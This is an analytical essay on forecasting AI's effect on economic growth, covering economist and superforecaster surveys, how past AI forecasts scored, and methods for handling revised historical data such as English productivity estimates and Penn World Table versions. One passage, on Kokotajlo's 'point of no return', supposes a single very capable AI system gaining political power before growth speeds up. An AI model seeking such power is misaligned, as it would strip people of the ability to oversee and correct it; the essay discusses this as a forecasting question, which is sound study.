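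Respondents estimated the probability of three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all five-day software jobs, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and research that once took years takes months or days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

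| Scenario for 2030 | Economists' average probability | Median US growth forecast, 2025–29 | Median US growth forecast, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39 per cent | 2.0 per cent a year | 2.0 per cent a year |
| Moderate | 47 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| Rapid | 14 per cent | 3.3 per cent | 3.5 per cent |
| All things considered | – | 2.5 per cent | 2.5 per cent |

The economists thought major progress in AI more likely than not, but expected it to leave American growth near its average of 2.4 per cent over the previous five years. They were more optimistic than most official forecasters, who expect around 2 per cent. The AI experts' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario was 5.3 per cent, and no group's forecast was close to 30 per cent.

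Forecasters often appealed to history in their written reasons. The economists' most common explanation for expecting modest growth was the delay before a new technology brings economic gains, and they cited electrification, cars and personal computers as examples. Several added that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Superforecasters relied most on past growth rates. Other reasons, such as an ageing population, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants, had little to do with past technologies.

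The delay can explain the forecasts for 2030, but it explains those for 2050 poorly. In the rapid scenario, the same economists expect generative AI to assist 62 per cent of working hours by 2050, so adoption would be well advanced. Their forecast of 3.5 per cent growth must therefore be due mostly to something else, either bottlenecks or the belief that much faster growth doesn't happen in rich countries.

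That belief matters a lot to the result. The economists' three growth forecasts for the late 2040s, weighted by their probabilities, average about 2.6 per cent. If growth in the rapid scenario were Korinek and Suh's 18 per cent instead of 3.5, the average would be 4.6 per cent, with the odds of rapid progress unchanged.

Karger and colleagues also found that economists disagree much more about what a given level of AI would do to growth than about how fast AI will improve. In their forecasts of growth up to 2030, disagreement about AI's effect on growth accounts for 16 per cent of the total variance, and disagreement about the speed of AI progress accounts for 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest is each person's own uncertainty. Cunningham, by contrast, had argued that people disagree about the AI and not the economics. The survey may understate disagreement about AI, because two people who both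 choose "rapid" can have very different systems in mind.

Karger et al. admit that their respondents may have anchored too much on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. Davidson suspected something similar about an earlier survey. Forecasts from a newer panel, surveyed in February 2026, also suggest anchoring. Its members thought rapid progress more likely than Karger's respondents did, but forecast only slightly higher growth.

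The time horizon has since reached 27 hours, or more than three working days. At the current pace it would pass 40 hours, or five working days, in about two months, though METR's measure requires success only half the time and the moderate scenario requires it nearly always.

### Is GDP the right measure?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, argues that GDP is a poor measure of takeoff because the decisive events could come before growth speeds up. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. AI capabilities cause both that loss and faster growth, but each with its own delay, so the two may not arrive together.

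Speeding up the world economy requires AI that is cheaper than workers in many jobs, followed by new factories and robots. A single very capable system might be enough to gain political power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market, so it would add little to output.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on its old growth trend. One reader replied that growth in the leading countries had already changed. Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700, so anyone watching Britain instead of the world would have had some warning. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the example.

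Perhaps he conceded too much. In the same data, Spain's population grew by 0.11 per cent a year before 1500 and by 0.13 per cent a year over the next two centuries, when Spain conquered Mexico and Peru. These figures are rough, and population is only a stand-in for output, but a forecaster watching Spanish growth would have seen almost no acceleration.

The case for using GDP is that a transformation of the economy must eventually show up there, whereas a test score may never lead to anything useful. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, takes this view. It follows 12 indicators, building on a list that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021, and compares each with what one would expect from its record from about 1997 to 2019. Seven are neutral, including growth in output and productivity. Three give mild evidence of takeoff and two give strong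 evidence, but the lab finds none decisive.

The two strong signals, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are weaker than they sound because both were rising long before generative AI. The lab deliberately treats a continuing rise as evidence, so it can count an old trend as a sign of takeoff.

The tracker also comes close to measuring labour's share in the AI supply chain, which is the test of whether labour is the new land. It estimates capital's share along the whole supply chain for electronics. That share is flat or slightly falling, so it shows no sign yet that machines are making machines without people.

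Kokotajlo's objection counts against using GDP as a warning sign of dangerous AI, but it doesn't apply to forecasts of GDP itself. Someone who infers from ordinary growth that dangerous AI must be years away is assuming that growth would speed up before dangerous AI arrived.

### How recent forecasts have scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

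| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems (Todd) | 32 per cent by end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23 per cent by end of 2026 | 53 per cent by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80 per cent of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
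| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Shorter-range forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median predictions for that year were mostly close. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected a top score of 40 per cent, and the best system scored 40.7. Their big miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where they underestimated the top score by 20 points.

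Todd attributes the longer misses to uncertainty about which trend to follow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the earlier average, so Todd often forecast something halfway between. METR's figures show how far off that was. If a one-hour horizon in March 2025 had doubled every seven months, the pace METR had measured since 2019, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. At the four-month pace seen since 2024, it would have reached 32 hours, and a doubling time halfway between gives 12. The best public models reached 27 hours, though on a different set of tasks.

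Extrapolation worked well for forecasters who used the recent trend rather than the long one. This is some evidence for giving more weight to new data, but it's only one episode. If progress had slowed in 2025, the cautious forecasts would have looked better. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may well prove too high.

Forecasts based on past economic growth have done better so far. Todd and most others expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has had none. This was easy to predict, because even people who expect explosive growth mostly expected it later. Their forecasts have not clearly differed, for any year so far, from those of economists who expect growth to stay near 2.5 per cent based on history. Even for 2025 to 2029, the economists in Karger's survey forecast annual growth only 1.3 points higher in the rapid scenario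 than in the slow one, and a recession or an ordinary boom could hide a gap of that size.

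## How should forecasters handle history that is still being revised?

Forecasters who use historical estimates should assume that some of them will be revised, and should work out beforehand how much revisions would change the forecast. Revisions can be large even when the evidence stays much the same. Between 2021 and 2025, Bouscasse and colleagues cut their main estimate of English productivity growth in the early nineteenth century from 18 to 5 per cent a decade, although they relied on similar records of wages and population and still dated the start of growth to 1600.

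### One study in four versions

| Version | Slower phase, growth per decade | Faster phase, growth per decade | Productivity in 1850 compared with 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 draft | 4 per cent, 1600–1810 | 18 per cent, after 1810 | 440 per cent higher |
| March 2023 draft | 3 per cent, 1600–1760 | 6 per cent, 1770–1860 | 130 per cent higher |
| September 2024 draft | 2 per cent, 1600–1800 | 5 per cent, 1810–1860 | 96 per cent higher |
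| Published paper, 2025 | 2 per cent, 1600–1800 | 5 per cent, 1810–1860 | 95 per cent higher |

In their 2021 draft, Bouscasse and colleagues included only land and labour in their main model. By 2023, they had added capital and let land matter less after 1760, so they attributed much less of the nineteenth century's growth to productivity. In the 2024 draft, they also assumed in their main model that the length of the working year stayed constant.

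The published paper still contains results close to the older ones. Its simplest model gives 4 and 19 per cent, and the variant in which the working year changes gives 3 and 6. The headline figures seem to have changed mostly because Bouscasse and colleagues chose a different model to put first. A careful reader could have predicted part of the change, because the team wrote in the 2021 draft that their measure of productivity was broad and would pick up improvements in land and capital.

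The error margins didn't show how much the estimates depended on the choice of model. In the published paper, the 95 per cent range for growth after 1810 is 17 to 22 per cent a decade in the simplest model and 3 to 8 per cent in the preferred one. The ranges don't overlap because each covers only the uncertainty that remains if its model is right. Roodman's margin of 16 years has the same limitation.

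Bouscasse and colleagues revised their conclusions along with their figures. In 2021, they wrote that their estimates contradicted Kremer's picture of very gradual acceleration, and that the Industrial Revolution really was revolutionary. In later versions, they dropped this argument from the introduction and added a footnote accepting that the very slow growth implied by Kremer's figures for 1200 to 1500 fell within their margin of error. A forecaster who cited the 2021 draft as evidence of a sudden break would now be relying on an argument that its authors no longer make.

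The 1600 date is more secure, but the four versions of the study are not independent evidence for it, because they all use Gregory Clark's wage series. Their agreement shows only that the date doesn't depend on how one models land, capital or the working year. A 2018 study by Wallis, Colson and Chilosi, which Bouscasse and colleagues cite, is stronger evidence. It found that the share of English workers in farming was stable in the sixteenth century and began a long fall around 1600. This finding comes from a different kind of record, so an error in builders' wages would not affect it.

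### A claim that its authors withdrew

Researchers sometimes withdraw a historical claim. In 2019 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods, who punish people for wronging others, appeared only after societies had grown to about a million people. This contradicted a theory that such beliefs had helped large societies form. Whitehouse's team retracted the study in 2021. According to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, other papers had cited it 49 times by then, enough to rank it as highly cited for its age.

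The problem was missing data. Whitehouse's team had used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological records. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues pointed out in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* that the databank listed the presence of moralising gods as unknown for 490 of the 801 observations, or 61 per cent. Whitehouse's team had entered all of these as societies without moralising gods, and had not mentioned this when describing their method. Most were smaller societies, whose beliefs could hardly enter the databank before somebody wrote them down. In Hawaii, for example, moralising gods first appear in the data when Europeans arrive. When Beheim and colleagues moved the first appearance one century earlier in each of the 12 regions, the result reversed.

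Critics of a *Nature* study posted their objections online in May 2019, within weeks of its publication, but the journal accepted their criticism only in February 2021 and published it, along with the retraction, that July. For more than two years, anyone who checked only the journal would have found an unchallenged result. Forecasters should therefore look for critical replies to the studies they depend on, as well as retractions.

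The retraction didn't settle the question either. Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, corrected the treatment of missing data, expanded the databank and again found that the largest rises in social complexity came before moralising gods. A forecaster who had changed their mind because of the 2019 study should have returned to their earlier view when Whitehouse's team withdrew it, since the retraction removed evidence for the claim but added none against it. They should then have judged the two later analyses on their merits.

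Series for world output also contain assumed values, such as the subsistence incomes usually used for years before 1500. Researchers who use these values disclose them, but a curve-fitting program treats an assumed $400 the same as a measured one. Before using any series, a forecaster should count how many of its figures come from evidence about the time and place they describe.

### What economists learned from revised income data

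Economists meet the same problem in modern statistics. Many of them compare countries using the Penn World Table, a database that converts national incomes into common prices. Each new version changes the estimates for past years. Equatorial Guinea was the slowest-growing of 40 African countries over the quarter-century from 1975 in version 6.1, but the second-fastest in version 6.2.

Johnson, Larson and colleagues (2013), in *Is newer better?*, found that such differences arose even though the compilers had used very similar data and almost identical methods. The estimates varied more for small economies and for years further from the benchmark year used for price comparisons, and much more over short periods. In a column about the research, Johnson and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions was 5.4 percentage points for growth in a single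 year, 1.6 points for growth averaged over ten years and 1.5 points over 29 years.

They then checked 13 major studies of why some countries grow faster than others, and found that the results of those using annual data held up less well when the version of the data changed. They advise researchers who use annual figures to show that their results hold with a different data source.

The Penn World Table's compilers have always graded the quality of their data, but most researchers ignored the grades. Johnson and colleagues name one notable exception, a 1992 study in which Gregory Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil repeated their analysis without the countries that had poor data. Forecasters could do the same with ancient figures, as Garfinkel did when he reran his regression without the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

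Ciccone and Jarocinski (2009) studied a method that uses data to choose among many possible explanations of economic growth, without favouring any in advance. Switching from version 6.1 to 6.2 of the Penn World Table's income data substantially changed the method's conclusions about government, trade, demography and geography. They concluded that the margins of error in income data were too large for this approach.

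A reply, *The impact of data revisions on the robustness of growth determinants*, traced much of the instability to how Ciccone and Jarocinski had set up the method. For example, the results were more stable when both versions of the data covered the same countries. The four versions of the English study likewise need to be compared over the same period. The slower phase ends in 1810 in one draft and in 1760 in another, so comparing 4 per cent with 3 per cent mixes a change of estimate with a change of period. The last column of the table avoids this problem because it always compares 1850 with 1500.

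Averaging over long periods helps much less with ancient data. In Kremer's figures, world population grew by about 0.037 per cent a year before 1 CE and 0.061 per cent from then until 1500. An error of 0.02 percentage points a year would remove almost the whole difference. Nobody would notice an error that small in the Penn World Table, but the acceleration forecasters want to detect in ancient times is about as small.

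The simplest precaution is for forecasters to record which version of each estimate they used. The economics blog Marginal Revolution still carries the 2021 abstract by Bouscasse and colleagues, which gives growth of 4 and then 18 per cent a decade, with no sign that the figures have changed. Clark's 2010 productivity series contained an error that he corrected only in 2016. He had commented that the swings in his series, if they weren't measurement errors, implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the pre-industrial economy. A forecaster who had recorded which version they used could quickly check whether the error affected their forecast.

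### Putting the errors into the model

Instead of picking one figure and hoping that it is right, a forecaster can treat the true figure as unknown. The published study by Bouscasse and colleagues does this for England's population. Its model assumes that

true population = recorded population + a random error

where each term is a logarithm, and a further constant sets the overall level before 1540. The random error can occasionally be very large, and its usual size can change in 1540, when better sources begin. No figure exists for the 1530s, so the model estimates one.

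Clark and Broadberry disagree about how many people lived in England before the Black Death. Bouscasse and colleagues allowed for both estimates in their model by assuming a 95 per cent chance that the peak population was between 4.5 and 6 million. In another test they treated Clark's wage series for builders, farm labourers and craftsmen as three imperfect measurements of one true wage.

The disputed figure for world population in 1 CE illustrates this method. Growth accelerated after that date if the population was below about 231 million, and slowed if it was higher. With Kremer's 170 million, acceleration looks certain. If a forecaster's best guess is instead 200 million, with a two-thirds chance that the truth lies between about 150 and 270 million, the probability of acceleration is 68 per cent. With the same relative uncertainty around Biraben's 255 million, it is 37 per cent.

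Treating a historical estimate as the truth plus random noise handles random mistakes much better than biased ones. McEvedy and Jones preferred 170 million partly because it fitted a rising curve. A model that treats their figure this way will have a wider range, but the middle of the range will still be too low if their reasoning was wrong. To correct for that, the forecaster has to read how they arrived at the number.

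### Averaging over rival readings

When the dispute is about what kind of process produced the figures, a forecaster can make a separate forecast for each reading of history and average them, weighting each by the probability of its reading. Widening the range for each figure doesn't help in this case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of explosive growth this century is 40 per cent if past growth accelerated smoothly, and 20 per cent if the Industrial Revolution was a single transition. A forecaster who gives smooth acceleration a weight of 0.6 calculates

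0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 32 per cent

If new research persuades the forecaster to cut that weight to 0.3, the result is

0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 20 = 26 per cent

Halving the weight on smooth acceleration lowers the forecast by only 6 points, because the two readings imply chances only 20 points apart. If a single transition implied a 35 per cent chance, the same change in weight would lower the forecast from 38 to 36.5 per cent. If it implied 2 per cent, the forecast would fall from about 25 to 13 per cent. Forecasters should therefore spend at least as much effort on what each reading implies for AI as on which reading is right.

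Cutting the weight on smooth acceleration from 0.6 to 0.3, as in the example, requires strong evidence. The odds fall from 3:2 to 3:7, so the new finding must be 3.5 times as likely under a single transition as under smooth acceleration. Few findings about the distant past are that informative.

Now suppose the finding came from a draft showing a sharp break, and the published version shows a much milder one, which is only 1.2 times as likely under a single transition. The forecaster should apply the new ratio to the original weight of 0.6, which gives a weight of 0.56 and a forecast of 31 per cent. Applying it to the weight of 0.3 would count both the draft and the published version, and would wrongly give a forecast of 25 per cent.

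Counting copies of one source as separate evidence causes a similar error. Suppose the forecaster starts with equal weights and finds a population series that is twice as likely under smooth acceleration as under the alternative. The weight on smooth acceleration rises to 0.67 and the forecast to 33 per cent. Four independent series of the same strength would raise the forecast to 39 per cent. But if all four come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, as most of the ancient figures do, the forecast stays at about 33 per cent.

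Agreement between versions of a study deserves some weight if the versions differ in a way that could have changed the answer. In every version of the English study, growth began before the Glorious Revolution, and at least 160 years passed between the start of growth and the faster phase. Both results hold however Bouscasse and colleagues treat land, but the size of the speed-up depends on that choice. Productivity growth rose 4.5-fold between the two phases in the 2021 draft, twofold in the 2023 draft and 2.5-fold in the published paper. The British precedent is therefore more reliable for the length of a takeoff than for its strength, although even the length depends partly on dates that Bouscasse and colleagues fixed in advance.

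### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

Forecasters who wait for a revision before deciding what it means can easily persuade themselves that it means very little. Karnofsky's note on Cold Takes is a good example of considering the question beforehand. He thought the existing data fit accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously, and asked what would happen to his argument if better data decisively ruled out acceleration.

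He would replace Roodman's extrapolation with Hanson's. He would keep his own argument that AI could set off explosive growth, because it comes from standard growth theory, but it would have less historical support. He also allowed for a mixed result, in which some periods show continuous acceleration and others look like separate growth modes.

The note has two weaknesses. Karnofsky considered only the main alternative he had come across, the growth modes view, which also leads to explosive growth. He did not ask what would follow if the Industrial Revolution was a single transition that cannot happen again. He also said his arguments would be "some amount weaker" without giving an amount, so nobody could check later whether he had changed his mind by enough.

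Adding numbers would fix this. The table continues the invented example, starting from a weight of 0.6 on smooth acceleration and a forecast of 32 per cent.

| Possible finding | How strongly it favours one reading | New weight on smooth acceleration | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population growth slowed between 1 and 1500 CE | Twice as likely under a single transition | 0.43 | 29 per cent |
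| English productivity grew slowly but steadily before 1600 | Twice as likely under smooth acceleration | 0.75 | 35 per cent |
| English productivity grew by 6 per cent a decade after 1810, not 5 | Equally likely under both | 0.60 | 32 per cent |

The ratios in the second column are guesses, and another forecaster might choose different ones. But writing them down before the research appears makes it harder to adjust them afterwards to protect the forecast. It also forces forecasters to admit how much their conclusions depend on the history. If Karnofsky's conclusions would be "about right" without accelerating growth in the past, then past acceleration gives them little support, and he should not give it much credit when the data look favourable either.

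### How far to trust an explicit model

These methods assume that a forecaster can put sensible numbers on rival readings of history, which Garfinkel doubts. In his exchange with Christiano, he said the past ten thousand years seem so complex and varied that he would be very surprised if a model with one variable, a noise term and a few fixed parameters described them well. He added that "we may in fact just be very ignorant."

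Roodman, who subtitled his technical paper "an outside view", thinks outside views are most useful in this situation. Models that ignore the historical details can reduce people's ignorance, at least about the near future, partly by making experts re-examine their assumptions. But he also warns against taking the label too seriously. A hyperbola and Hanson's series of exponentials are both arguably outside views, so the label is no reason to prefer either one.

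Roodman's other argument is that an explicit model can fail a test. Garfinkel had defined the hyperbolic hypothesis as the claim that growth "tended to be roughly proportional" to output. Roodman objected that nobody can calculate how poor the fit must be to contradict "tended" and "roughly". A model that specifies its errors can be contradicted by the data. For example, if someone fits an S-shaped curve to world population and the curve goes flat in 1950, the real population is above the curve at every later date, and a standard test for correlated errors would show that the curve is wrong.

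Roodman's model failed a test of this kind on the nineteenth century, and he considers it one of the model's virtues that its shortcomings can be measured. In his essay for general readers, he calls it the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen, then adds, "That and a dollar will buy you an apple." He also concedes that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may give no more insight than a verbal argument.

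The English productivity study partly supports both of them. Bouscasse and colleagues used an explicit model, and their first estimate for the nineteenth century still fell far outside the final range, much as Garfinkel's pessimism would suggest. But because they wrote out the equations, readers can see that the assumption about land accounts for most of the gap. A historian who described the same period only in words could have made the same mistake about land, and it would have been much harder to find.

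Garfinkel's ignorance doesn't imply that growth will stay slow. Christiano takes it to mean that growth might accelerate soon, and Garfinkel accepted that this more ignorant view might well be correct. Garfinkel also considered a single transition and a noisy hyperbola at least comparably plausible. With equal weights, the invented example gives 30 per cent, only 2 percentage points below the forecast of someone who puts 0.6 on smooth acceleration.

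A forecaster can combine the two positions by using explicit models to find out which assumptions matter, and then allowing for more uncertainty than the models imply. One way is to reserve some probability, perhaps a tenth or a fifth, for the possibility that none of the listed readings of the history is right. The forecaster has to use judgement to choose a forecast for that case, but leaving it out amounts to claiming that the list is complete.

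Roodman's approach to combining views needs more care. His model makes very large future outcomes so likely that the expected value of future output, the average over all possible outcomes, is infinite. He points out that mixing even a tiny amount of this model into a forecast of stagnation makes the combined expected value infinite too. His arithmetic is correct, but the average no longer responds to evidence, since cutting the weight on his model from 5 per cent to one in a million would leave the average infinite.

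Averaging probabilities avoids this problem. In Roodman's model, an explosion this century is nearly certain, so giving the model a weight of 5 per cent adds at most about 5 percentage points to the chance of explosive growth, and a weight of one in a million adds almost nothing. A forecaster who wants new historical research to be able to change the forecast should therefore average probabilities rather than expected output.
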